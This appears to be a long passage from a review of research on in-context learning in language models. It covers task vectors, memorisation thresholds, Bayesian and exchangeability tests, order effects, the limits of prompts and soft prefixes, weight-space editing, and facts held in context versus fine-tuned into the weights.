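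The task vector after n pairs is φ = (1/n) Σ λ(previous state, state), and the prediction is ψ(current state, φ). The encoding λ has to be non-linear. If each pair's vector were the sum of one vector for each of its two states, the average would depend only on how often each state occurred, not on which state followed which. When the researchers replaced the task vector from a sequence generated by chain A with one from chain B, the network predicted according to chain B. They also found that the vector encodes the posterior over the training chains more than it encodes the transition frequencies.

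Gibson and colleagues show that a task vector is not always a sign of memorised tasks. A stripped-down network with only the recognition circuit also predicted new chains well when its task vector was large enough and it was trained on a very large number of chains. The task vectors that researchers have extracted from language models therefore don't prove that those models are selecting from a stored list.

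### Two thresholds in the number of tasks

Every network starts by predicting from single-state frequencies. If the number of training chains, K, is below about 94, the network then learns to recognise those chains, first by single states and gradually by pairs, and does poorly on new ones. If K is higher, it abruptly forms an induction head and predicts new chains as well as the ideal estimator does.

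This first threshold depends on how quickly the competing circuits form. The circuit that predicts better early on gets more weight in the output, so it also receives more of the training signal and leaves less for the other. The time needed to form an induction head hardly depends on K, whereas memorising takes longer when there are more chains to store. At K = 94, some of 64 training runs that differed only in their random starting weights formed an induction head quickly, while others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

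Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing only the induction circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the network the chain's identity, which makes memorising easier, raised it about tenfold. Neither intervention changed the K chains, so the number of training tasks alone isn't enough to predict whether a network will generalise.

Between the first threshold and a second one, the network generalises for a while and then switches to memorising. The switch comes later as K rises, and the researchers extrapolate that the delay becomes infinite at around K = 7,000. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that the network memorises, puts the second threshold at about 5,000. Above the second threshold, the network should generalise however long it trains.

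The second threshold appears to come from limited capacity. In the stripped-down network, it rose roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to a point. Removing one hidden layer from the MLP that reads the vector lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, while adding layers to the part that encodes the pairs made little difference. Retrieving thousands of stored tables seems to be harder for the network than working out which one applies. Both thresholds come from one small network with ten states, so they do not indicate where a threshold would lie for a language model.

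### Why one strategy gives way to the other

It is odd that a network generalises first and memorises later, because its loss is always measured on its training chains, where memorising gives the lower loss. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor. Both are Bayesian, but the memorising predictor's prior covers only the training tasks, while the generalising predictor's prior covers the whole family those tasks came from.

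After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

a · N^(1−α) · (loss advantage) − (complexity gap)

The loss advantage is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training tasks. The complexity gap is how much longer its program would be, which the researchers estimate by compressing its code and stored data. The constants a and α, with α between 0 and 1, determine how fast evidence builds up. At first the complexity gap outweighs the loss advantage, which favours the simpler, generalising predictor. As N grows, the loss advantage comes to outweigh the gap, which favours the memorising predictor.

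Suppose that α is 0.5 and that a times the loss advantage is 1. With a complexity gap of 100, the two strategies become equally favoured after 10,000 steps. If storing more tasks doubles the gap to 200, this takes 40,000 steps. The time before the switch therefore grows faster than the number of tasks, which Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed in experiments. Networks with wider MLP layers memorised more, as if the penalty on complexity were smaller.

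The researchers fitted only three constants to predict the outputs of transformers throughout training on urn draws, linear regression and classification. In regression the formula explained 97% of the variation on average, which is impressive for something so simple. But the formula assumes a preference for simple solutions, and its constants have to be fitted to the same networks whose behaviour it explains.

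*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives a similar pattern without fitting anything. Its documents come from D topics, each of which is a list of probabilities for V words. After t words, the generalising predictor assigns probability (c + 1) / (t + V) to a word that has occurred c times. The specialised predictor stores the D topics and infers which one the document comes from.

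The timing differs because the two predictors must learn different numbers of parameters. The counting rule belongs to a family with V² parameters, however many topics there are. The specialised predictor needs about D × V parameters, and its excess loss after training on T words from each of N documents is roughly DV / (2NT). It therefore takes over once there are more training words than parameters. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, this takes about 16,000 training words, or 128 documents of 128 words. Doubling the number of topics would double this figure but would not change when the counting rule appears. One-layer transformers followed both predictions closely.

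On this theory, the ability to handle new topics fades as the training corpus grows, unless something constrains the learner. That fits Gibson and colleagues' second threshold, where the constraint is the network's limited capacity. A developer could also constrain the learner by stopping training earlier.

Cagnetta and Christensen object, with some justification, to the word "memorising" for the specialised strategy. The network stores the topics, not the training documents, and it predicts new documents on those topics well, but it loses the ability to deal with a new topic.

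### When earlier examples get in the way

A context may also contain evidence for more than one task. A user of a chat model might sort reviews one way and then sort them by length, and the earlier examples would still be in C.

In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) tested this with small transformers they had trained on linear and quadratic functions of two inputs. Each test prompt contained up to 20 examples of a linear function, followed by up to 20 of a quadratic one, and the network had to predict another value of the quadratic function. Without any linear examples, the error was almost zero after more than two quadratic ones. Linear examples raised the error, and the more there were, the more quadratic examples the network needed to recover. Each further quadratic example helped less than the one before. The pattern was similar when the order of the tasks was reversed.

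How well a network recovered when the prompt switched to a quadratic function depended on its training. Networks trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest, but they had become worse at linear functions. Networks trained on a random mixture from the start recovered least, and after a long run of linear examples, further quadratic examples barely helped them.

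Every training sequence came from a single function, so it was reasonable for the networks to treat each prompt the same way. Under that assumption, the examples from before the switch are evidence about the current task and should not be ignored. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of a general defect in how transformers adapt. Training on sequences that do switch might remove much of the interference, though Rød and colleagues did not try it.

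There is also some evidence of interference in a pretrained language model. Rød and colleagues describe a study in which Coleman and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, on questions about a set of short stories. The model could answer every question when each story had its own context, but accuracy fell to about 75% with eight stories in one context. Summarising the earlier stories did not help, but deleting the oldest ones kept performance stable. This interference comes more from stories competing for attention than from conflicting tasks, but it similarly suggests that someone who changes task may do better with a fresh context.

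### What counts as new for a large model

The controlled experiments largely settle the dispute for small networks. The same architecture can recognise old tasks or learn new ones, depending on the number of training tasks, the length of training and the network's capacity. A single network can do both at different times.

These factors conflict in a large language model. The enormous variety of tasks in its pretraining text favours general methods, but its huge capacity and amount of training data favour storing those tasks. Nobody can count the tasks in web text or say where one ends and the next begins, so the thresholds can't be applied.

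For the same reason, it is hard to say whether reversed labels are a new task. Pretraining text contains sarcasm, codes and games in which "yes" means "no". Even a model that had never been trained on reversed sentiment labels might combine two abilities it already has, judging a review and swapping two words. Whether that counts as learning depends partly on how we define learning.

Made-up labels are a cleaner test, because the model has to get at least the pairing of labels with classes from the context. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters do this. Heads in the upper layers match the class of the new sentence against the classes of the examples, then copy the matching label. When the labels were meaningful words, the same kinds of head accounted for the examples' influence on the answer, while the influence of the words' usual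 meanings came from elsewhere in the network. In one family of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, heads that the paper calls brakes suppressed the influence of word meaning more strongly in the models that followed reversed labels more. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) also finds separate heads for recognising a task and for promoting the correct label within it.

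In these models, recognition and learning can happen in the same forward pass. The model learns from C to label complaints "foo", but it uses what is already in θ to tell complaints from praise.

A harder test would make the task's structure new as well as its labels. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) arranges words along a line or on a grid and shows the model only a random walk from word to neighbouring word. The model must then use this layout to solve a task defined by a few examples. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, did better than open models, especially when the layout was a simple line. They could not have memorised the particular layout, but they had presumably read many descriptions of lines and grids.

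## Do the model's predictions follow the rules of probability?

Recognising an old task and learning a new one can both count as Bayesian inference, given a suitable prior, so the Bayesian account is hard to refute with accuracy scores alone. But the rules of probability impose some conditions that hold for any prior, and researchers can test whether a model meets them.

The vertical bar in M(x | C; θ) denotes conditional probability, and for strings of tokens this is strictly correct. A model assigns every possible text a probability, which is the product of its next-token probabilities, and its prediction after C is the conditional probability that follows from these. This is true of every language model, however badly it predicts. The Bayesian account is a stronger claim, which can be true only if the probabilities of different texts are related in particular ways.

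### What consistent predictions require

Suppose that C lists, in random order, patients who took a drug and whether each recovered. The order carries no information, so "recovered, ill" and "ill, recovered" should be equally probable. Statisticians call such data exchangeable. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild conditions, a predictor treats an endless sequence as exchangeable exactly when it behaves like a Bayesian who has a prior over tasks and treats the examples as independent once the task is known.

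A second condition, the martingale property, follows from the first. If the model generates further patients itself, its prediction for a later patient may rise in some runs and fall in others, but the average across runs must equal its original prediction, because it has received no new data.

A model can break both conditions. Suppose it gives the first patient a 0.6 chance of recovery and the second a 0.5 chance, regardless of the first patient's outcome. Then "recovered, ill" has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and "ill, recovered" has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The average prediction also drops from 0.6 to 0.5 without any data. A consistent model might instead give the second patient a 0.7 chance if the first recovered and a 0.45 chance if the first stayed ill. Both orders would then have probability 0.18, and the average would stay at 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6.

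### A trial with half its patients missing

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain why this matters with an imagined clinical trial. A company compares a new headache drug with ibuprofen in 100 patients, 50 on each drug, and records who is free of symptoms after four hours. Halfway through, the company must decide whether to stop early. It gives a language model the 50 results so far, has the model generate data for the other 50 patients, and repeats this many times. If the new drug does well enough on average across these simulated trials, the company continues the real one.

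The answer should not depend on whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first. Inventing patients 51 to 99 first also should not change the model's prediction for patient 100, on average. If it does, the company's decision rests partly on information that the model made up. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

If the martingale property holds, the variation among long completions of the trial measures uncertainty about the drug's success rate, which the company could reduce by recruiting more patients. Without the property, the company can't separate that uncertainty from the chance variation between patients, which recruiting more of them would not remove.

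### What the tests found

The researchers used three kinds of artificial data, for which they knew the right answer:

- zeros and ones, with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for a one
- numbers from a bell curve with a mean of −1, 0 or 1
- short texts about patients, in which a disease had probability 0.7 with a symptom and 0.3 without it

The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on fewer tasks, GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The prompts stated that the samples were independent draws from one distribution. For the numerical data, each model continued the sequence 200 times. The researchers compared the average of the first half of the continuations with that of the second half, and checked whether the difference fell within the range that a Bayesian predictor would produce by chance. They also checked whether each value was as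 closely related to later values as to the one right after it.

With 50 observed zeros and ones and 25 generated, most models stayed within the Bayesian range, though GPT-4 did not for two of the three probabilities. With 100 generated, models left the range more often. On the bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian prediction in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient texts. They also did worse than the larger GPT-3 on the zeros and ones, which Falck and colleagues suggest may be due to instruction tuning. That would fit the meta-training argument, which covers training on prediction but not later training.

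Uncertainty also shrank at the wrong rate. For a Bayesian learner, quadrupling the number of observations roughly halves the spread of the estimated probability. The spread fell more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had little data.

The drift over long sequences is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Falck and colleagues themselves point out, small chances of error add up. If a model has a 1% chance of slipping out of the task at each step, 22% of 25-step sequences will contain a slip, and 63% of 100-step ones. A model could therefore predict the next patient very well and still do poorly at inventing 50 in a row. The failures over short sequences are harder to explain this way, and the researchers removed outlying runs before calculating their statistics.

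Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the martingale test on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had the models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence and recorded the probability of each option at every step. In their main example, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. This is the reverse of the earlier pattern, perhaps because these sequences started from only a question, while those of Falck and colleagues started from at least 20 observations.

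Llama's answers did not become more accurate when its predictions settled down. On a test of common-sense questions, its accuracy was 78% when it answered once and 50% when the researchers used its long sequences of answers. Starting the prompt with five independently drawn answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Kim and colleagues also found that less drift did not always mean better-calibrated probabilities, so a model's predictions can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

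### How much order matters in practice

Shuffling a prompt is a more direct test of exchangeability. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten orders of each of ten sets of examples on 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5 nano. Reordering the same examples changed accuracy by about 2.0 percentage points (one standard deviation), compared with 2.3 points for changing the examples themselves. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. No order was good everywhere, and the best order for one set of mathematics problems did about as well as a random order on another.

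A shift of two points in accuracy can hide many more changed answers, since some go from wrong to right while others go the opposite way. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, counted the changes directly. In May 2026 they gave 18 models the same material in six orders and recorded how often at least one order changed the result. The rates for the strongest model from each of three companies were:

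| Material reordered | Gemini Pro 3.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 11% | 13% | 9% |
| Evidence passages | 13% | 24% | 23% |
| Ranked documents | 8% | 11% | 26% |
| Images | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| Text and images mixed | 25% | 26% | 24% |

The smallest model changed its result on an average of 62% of items. More capable models were more stable, but the best still changed its result on an average of 13.4%. Some of these changes would have happened without reordering, because a model's output can vary from run to run. Paruchuri and colleagues repeated a single order six times on two Gemini models and found substantially fewer changes than with six different orders. They did not run this control on the Claude and ChatGPT models, so order may account for less of the change in those models' results.

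Order has larger effects when a model also decides when to stop gathering evidence. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, reordering the early evidence changed 29% to 53% of final outcomes, depending on the model. Much of this seems to have happened because models stopped early in one order but not in another. When most models reached the same point in a case under both orders, they gave the candidate diseases similar probabilities, and their final diagnoses differed in 6% to 21% of cases.

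Evidence can also affect a prediction more when it comes early. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one informative item at different points among nine neutral ones, and in four models the item changed the prediction more when it came first. Writing out reasoning made little difference to this effect. However, *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning models were generally less affected by the order of conflicting evidence, so reasoning may reduce some order effects but not others.

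### Replies to the test

One could reply, following the meta-training argument of Genewein and colleagues, that we shouldn't expect an exact match because training only approaches the Bayesian predictor. Falck and colleagues accept that a pretrained model can only approximate Bayesian learning, and say they looked for departures too large to count as approximation error. The reply is fair, but without a measure of how far the model is from the ideal, it could be used to excuse any failure.

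Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, offer one. They concede that exact exchangeability fails and ask what the failure costs in log loss, the measure that pretraining minimises. For data whose order carries no information, they prove that

average excess loss of one order = excess loss of the order-averaged prediction + cost of using only one order

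where "excess" means relative to the ideal Bayesian predictor. They tested two Qwen2.5 models on sequences of random zeros and ones. After 256 symbols, the excess loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion one, whereas predicting a fair coin costs a full bit. With only a few examples, the models' predictions were also closer to a Bayesian predictor's than to the raw frequencies, which give zero probability to anything that hasn't appeared yet.

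This is good evidence that the models are approximately Bayesian on a simple task, but the order of the examples can change a prediction noticeably while adding little to the log loss. Suppose the ideal probability is 0.7 and a model gives 0.6 for one order and 0.8 for another. The mean of the two predictions is exactly right, and using a single order adds only 0.036 bits of log loss on average. A doctor might still make a different decision at 0.6 than at 0.8.

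The measure also doesn't test the clinical trial case, because Chlon and colleagues scored predictions from data they supplied, not data the model had generated. A model could score well on their measure and still drift as it generates simulated patients.

Another reply is that Bayesian curves like those in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* closely predict average behaviour. This doesn't answer the martingale test, which is also about averages. Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed data for each run, so the drift they found remained after averaging over orders.

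The averages are not always Bayesian either. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) attributes most errors in coin-flip predictions to poor priors and finds the updates consistent with Bayes' rule. But a poor prior should matter less as data accumulates, and *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found errors in tests of up to 100 flips, given one per turn to seven open models. Small models' predictions often moved too little, while larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 1. For example, after 75 heads in 100 flips, the ideal probability of heads is 76/102, or about 0.75. Part of the overshoot may come from asking the models to predict the next flip. The best single guess for such a coin is always heads, and a model trained to give correct answers may put most of its probability there. The smaller models' results also changed visibly when all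 the flips came in one prompt.

Order often carries information in natural text. Sentences in a story, steps in an argument and daily prices lose information when shuffled, so using position helps a model predict them. Chlon and colleagues traced the order effect to position encoding, the signal that marks where each token stands. Small transformers that they trained without it showed no order effect. In Qwen2.5 7B, restarting the position count at every example reduced the variation between orders about 21-fold on a task where order was irrelevant, but made predictions slightly less accurate. On a task where the first example had a special role, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

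This reply explains the failures better than the others do, but it also weakens the original claim. A Bayesian predictor that expects ordered text can reasonably respond to order at first, but it should have largely stopped after a statement that the draws are independent and up to 100 observations that look independent. So these models don't treat examples simply as independent evidence about a task, even when the prompt describes them as independent. The approximate claim about the next prediction from supplied data still stands, and its best support comes from small models and simple tasks.

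### Probabilities that a model states

Most users never see token probabilities and instead ask the model to write a number. Nothing in the network forces these numbers to agree with each other. Filbry and colleagues asked models for forecasts of related events, such as whether a film would reach a given review score. A film can't be more likely to score at least 95% than at least 90%. When each question had its own chat, more than half the sets of answers broke the rule being tested, for nearly every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

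Newer models can be fairly consistent even across separate chats. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether models follow the law of total probability. Suppose a model gives a news source a 0.6 chance of being careful, and a report a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if not. It should then give the report a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. The gaps were larger for the other five models. GLM 5.3's gaps mostly changed with the wording of the question, so averaging over several wordings would reduce them, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to persist across wordings.

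In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors. When the gap exceeded 0.5 in log-odds, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the gap was at most 0.1. Part of this is inevitable, since two different numbers can't both be right, but users can still use the gap to check an answer without knowing the correct one.

Someone who needs a consistent set of probabilities for a calculation should therefore ask for them in one chat. Separate chats are better for testing whether the numbers are reliable, because in a shared chat the model can make its later answers consistent with the first. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to order effects. Paruchuri and colleagues found that it understated the risk of a changed answer by 9 to 62 percentage points.

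When the order of documents or examples has no meaning, a user can try several orders and average the probabilities. An answer that changes between orders deserves less trust, but one that stays the same may still be wrong. Chlon and colleagues found that averaging 16 orders hardly changed accuracy on a general-knowledge test. Of the 359 questions the model got wrong after averaging, it got 319 wrong in every order. Shuffling is a mistake when the order has meaning, as in a patient's history or a series of contract amendments.

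## Can a context do everything that a change of weights can?

A few examples can make a frozen model far more useful, even if it follows the rules of probability only loosely. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, on six tasks: giving antonyms, naming capitals, forming the past tense, translating into French, doubling a number, and adding seven to a number. When the prompt contained only an input and the word "Output:", the model was right 0.3% of the time and usually copied the input. When sixteen examples preceded the same prompt, accuracy rose to 89.3%.

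The bare prompt gives no hint of the task, so a person would also have scored close to zero. Most of the gain probably comes from indicating which of the model's existing abilities the task requires. Skianis and Likas did not test a prompt that stated the task in words, which might have produced much of the same gain.

Accuracy rose from 42.4% with one example to 77.7% with four and 85.1% with eight, but going from 16 to 32 raised it only to 89.6%. On difficult datasets, however, hundreds or thousands of examples improved results in several studies cited by Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*.

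More text can also do harm. Lampinen and colleagues placed whole collections of documents in the context of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model since replaced by newer ones. As the context grew, the documents began to interfere with each other. For the largest collections, the researchers therefore used only one document in eight, which was possible because the documents partly repeated each other.

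Some tasks stay hard even when the examples make them obvious. Skianis and Likas also tested larger Qwen2.5 models. With sixteen examples of Pig Latin ("cheese" becomes "eesechay"), the model with 7 billion parameters scored 43.7% and the one with 14 billion scored 73.7%. On reversing the letters of a word, they scored only 14% and 36%. Here the obstacle seems to be the skill in θ, since the task is clear from the examples.

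### Two limits on prompting

Genewein and colleagues showed that a prompt can always make an ideal Bayesian predictor close to optimal for a single task that had a positive prior in pretraining. A long enough sample of typical data from the task is sufficient, because it concentrates the posterior on that task. In general, though, no prompt can do the same for a mixture of tasks or a substantially new task.

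A coin example shows why mixtures are a problem. Suppose a predictor was trained on coins of every bias, all equally likely. Its probability that the next flip is heads is then (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). The target is a game with two coins, which land heads with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Someone picks one at random and flips it repeatedly. The ideal predictor for this game has to work out which coin was picked.

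| Flips so far | Ideal for the two coins | Trained on all biases |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 5 heads | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 5 heads, 5 tails | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 heads, 5 tails | 0.68 | 0.54 |

In the two-coin game, each head multiplies the odds of the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four, so five of each cancel out. One more head makes the odds 4 to 1, and the probability of another head becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. For the predictor trained on all biases, five heads and five tails are evidence of a roughly fair coin. One more head hardly changes that, so the predicted probability of another head is 7/13, or about 0.54.

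A prompt of heads and tails can't close this gap, because it only adds to the counts. After a prompt of ten heads and ten tails, the first head of the game moves the prediction from 0.50 to just 0.52. With no prompt, the prediction is nearly right after one head but too high after five. The predictor's posterior over biases has a single peak whatever the prompt, while the game requires peaks at both 0.2 and 0.8.

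A single coin is much easier. For a coin with a 0.2 probability of heads, a prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails leads the model to predict heads with probability 0.21, and a few more flips barely change that prediction.

Genewein and colleagues describe exceptions. If pretraining had included no coins with a bias between one third and two thirds, a balanced prompt would leave two separate groups of biases possible. One can also build a predictor that reads the start of its prompt as a program specifying a new prior, though they call this construction artificial and unlike current pretraining. But a user can do something similar in words by telling a chat model that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. If pretraining has taught the model to use such statements, the two-coin game is effectively one of its pretraining tasks. The limit for mixtures therefore depends on what counts as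 one task, and it may matter less for a language model than for a network that has seen only coin flips.

The limit for new tasks has the same difficulty. A task is substantially new if it requires behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the pretraining mixture. A coin with a bias of 0.37 isn't a new task, even if that exact bias never came up in training, because the counting rule handles it. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to judge whether a task is substantially new for frontier models. They also consider an idealised universal predictor, whose prior includes every computable pattern. For any computable target, some prompt brings this predictor close to it, but the prompt may have to be extremely long.

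### Prefixes that are not text

A developer can get around some of these limits with a soft prefix, a short series of vectors placed before the input, where the vectors for ordinary tokens would go. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors for the target task while θ stays the same. A soft prefix therefore counts as a context in the formula y = M(x | C; θ), although it can't be written as text.

Genewein and colleagues compared soft prefixes with text prompts on a small transformer and an LSTM that they had trained on coins of all biases. None of the 64 possible text prompts of six flips made either network optimal for a single coin of bias 0.2. A soft prefix of the same length, with 768 adjustable numbers, made both networks optimal. They also remained accurate well beyond the sequence length used for tuning.

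In the two-coin game, a soft prefix improved the predictions but did not make them optimal, even with 25 positions instead of six. Retraining all the weights did make them optimal. In the transformer, so did LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices. The theory rules out optimal predictions from a text prompt in this game, but it doesn't strictly cover soft prefixes, since they aren't data that any task could have produced. Their failure here is therefore informative.

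Soft prefixes can also improve the predictions of a transformer with random weights. The Bayesian account can't explain this, because such a model has learned no tasks for a prompt to select. With a tuned prefix, the transformer's predictions came close to the ideal for coins of all biases, though they deteriorated rapidly on sequences longer than those used for tuning. An untrained LSTM hardly improved. In the transformer, the prefix vectors must have been using computations that random weights happen to provide.

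### What short prompts can reach

Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems, offers a more optimistic measure of what prompts can do. It defines a system's reachable set as every output that some input can produce. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to three open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. They picked a target token for each of a set of short Wikipedia passages, then searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the most likely next token.

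They found such a prompt for the word that actually came next in at least 97% of cases, and for the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely in at least 85%. When they drew targets uniformly from the whole vocabulary, the success rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46%, though a few of the least likely tokens needed a prompt of only four tokens or fewer. The true percentages may be higher, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists.

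Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what a prompt can do, for a single attention layer. The fixed passage shifts the layer's output away from the target, and each prompt token can offset only a limited amount of that shift. If the shift exceeds the combined limit for all the prompt's tokens, no prompt of that length can reach the target. Longer prompts can therefore reach more outputs.

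These results are compatible with the limits on prompting because they concern something much weaker than a skill. The researchers looked for a separate prompt for each passage and target, whereas a skill requires one prompt that works for all inputs. A string that makes "chaud" the next token after one passage does not help the model translate "wet". The experiments also covered only one token at a time, and only which token was most likely, whereas the coin game requires the whole distribution to be right after every sequence of flips.

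Later work has not closed these gaps. The review *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes control over outputs of several tokens as limited, and lists steering a model's whole output distribution as an open question.

### Writing the examples into the weights

A separate question is whether a change of θ can do everything that a context does. Skianis and Likas tested this in their main experiment using weight-space programming, in which one language model edits the weights of another. Each of four frontier models received the weights of the half-billion-parameter Qwen model, sixteen examples of a task and the exact format of the test. It could overwrite any weight and run the small model up to 50 times, but couldn't use gradient descent. The aim was for the small model to perform the task without examples in its prompt.

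The instructions didn't mention in-context learning, but in 89 of 138 runs the editors' main strategy was to add a task vector. They typically measured how the examples shifted the residual stream at the end of the prompt, then wrote that shift into the weights. The smallest edits used only a few units of an MLP layer. Each unit has a detector that responds to the end of a prompt in the test format, and a vector that the unit adds when the detector responds. On ordinary text, the unit adds almost nothing. In most runs the editors used the term "task vector" or "function vector", so they were applying a technique they already knew.

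The table gives accuracy in the test format and in a question-and-answer format the editors had not seen, along with the typical number of weights changed. It includes only completed runs.

| Method | Test format | New format | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in context | 89.3% | 89.1% | 0 |
| Edit by Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 13.4% | 8,512 |
| Edit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 31.1% | 4.4 million |
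| Edit by Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 16.0% | 374,080 |
| Edit by GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 12.8% | 545,664 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 86.5% | 56.0% | 494 million |
| Fine-tuning, rank-1 change | 88.2% | 48.1% | 4.4 million |

Examples in the context, fine-tuning and the edits worked about equally well in the test format. But fine-tuning gained more from extra data. From 16 to 32 examples, fine-tuning all the weights improved by about four points and overtook in-context learning, which had almost stopped improving.

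The comparison favors the editors in two ways. Opus 5.5 finished only 14 of its 18 runs, and its average falls to 80.5% if the unfinished runs are scored as they stood. The editors also already knew the tasks and wrote extra word pairs, which in some runs included almost all the hidden test inputs. When limited to the sixteen examples, Gemini 4 Argon scored 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra 81.0%, compared with 86.5% to 88.2% for fine-tuning.

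The difference is larger in the new format, where the edits failed because their detectors responded to the old one. Specifying four formats to the editor in advance raised its average accuracy across them from 32% to 78% but lowered its accuracy in the original format from 93% to 84%. On five further formats, these broader edits scored only 20.9% and the fine-tuned models 17% to 30%, while examples in the context scored 79.9%. The context had an advantage because Skianis and Likas rewrote its examples in each new format, but someone using it in practice would do the same.

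Skianis and Likas also tried a patch based on the theorem that a context acts like a change of weights. It reached only 13% on average, with 59% on capitals and 0% on French and arithmetic. The theorem gives an exact patch for each input, whereas this method averaged the patches for sixteen inputs and applied the average at one layer. Skianis and Likas note that a better implementation might work better.

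Mazzawi and colleagues had more success by fitting one reusable patch at every layer of Gemma 3 1B. The patched model matched the prompted one on adding and multiplying lists of numbers, and came close on translation from French, with 92.7% against 97.4%. On capitals it scored 47.6% against 79.0%. The patch could also store new information. The patched model recalled 91% of 32 invented facts, while the original model recalled all of them from its context. As with the edits, accuracy fell sharply when the questions used a different template.

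Changing the weights can also add abilities that examples don't bring out. Given sixteen examples of naming a word's last letter, Qwen2.5-7B reached 68.5% accuracy with the examples in its context and 77.5% after LoRA training on them. It reached 99.3% after Gemini 4 Argon edited its weights. Gemini used the spelling of all 68,923 alphabetic tokens in the vocabulary to compute a detector for last letters, then wrote the detector into the weights. However, Gemini had far more information to work with than the sixteen pairs, and its edit changed 2.7 billion of the model's roughly 7 billion weights.

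### Facts in the context and facts in the weights

Word tasks mostly draw on what a model already knows. To compare how well models use new information, Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either by fine-tuning it on them or by placing them in its context. They then asked it questions whose answers followed from the facts but were not stated in any document.

In one test about fictional celebrities, a document might say that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and the model is asked who directed that film. Models often fail such questions after fine-tuning, a problem known as the reversal curse. Gemini almost always chose the right name from four options when all the documents were in its context, but almost never did after ordinary fine-tuning.

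The fine-tuned model's near-zero score is below the roughly one quarter that random guessing would get. In the training data, some other celebrities' names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always chose one of those names, whatever the question was. The score therefore reflects this habit as well as a failure to reverse the facts. On simpler reversals with made-up words, where "femp are more dangerous than glon" implies that glon are less dangerous than femp, the context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning.

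Other questions required combining two facts, such as inferring that all troff are yomp because all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. Putting the facts in the context again worked much better than fine-tuning. The advantage was smaller in a larger set of facts about 110 categories, which were based on real animals and objects but had nonsense names. Fine-tuned models got some reversals right there, perhaps because they could infer the answer from related facts. Neither method worked well on categories for which the documents gave only a parent category.

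Lampinen and colleagues had a language model read the documents in its context and write out what followed from them. Adding these consequences to the training data greatly improved the fine-tuned model, which then did as well as a model given the documents in context, and sometimes better. In effect, this moves the inference from the time of use to the time of training.

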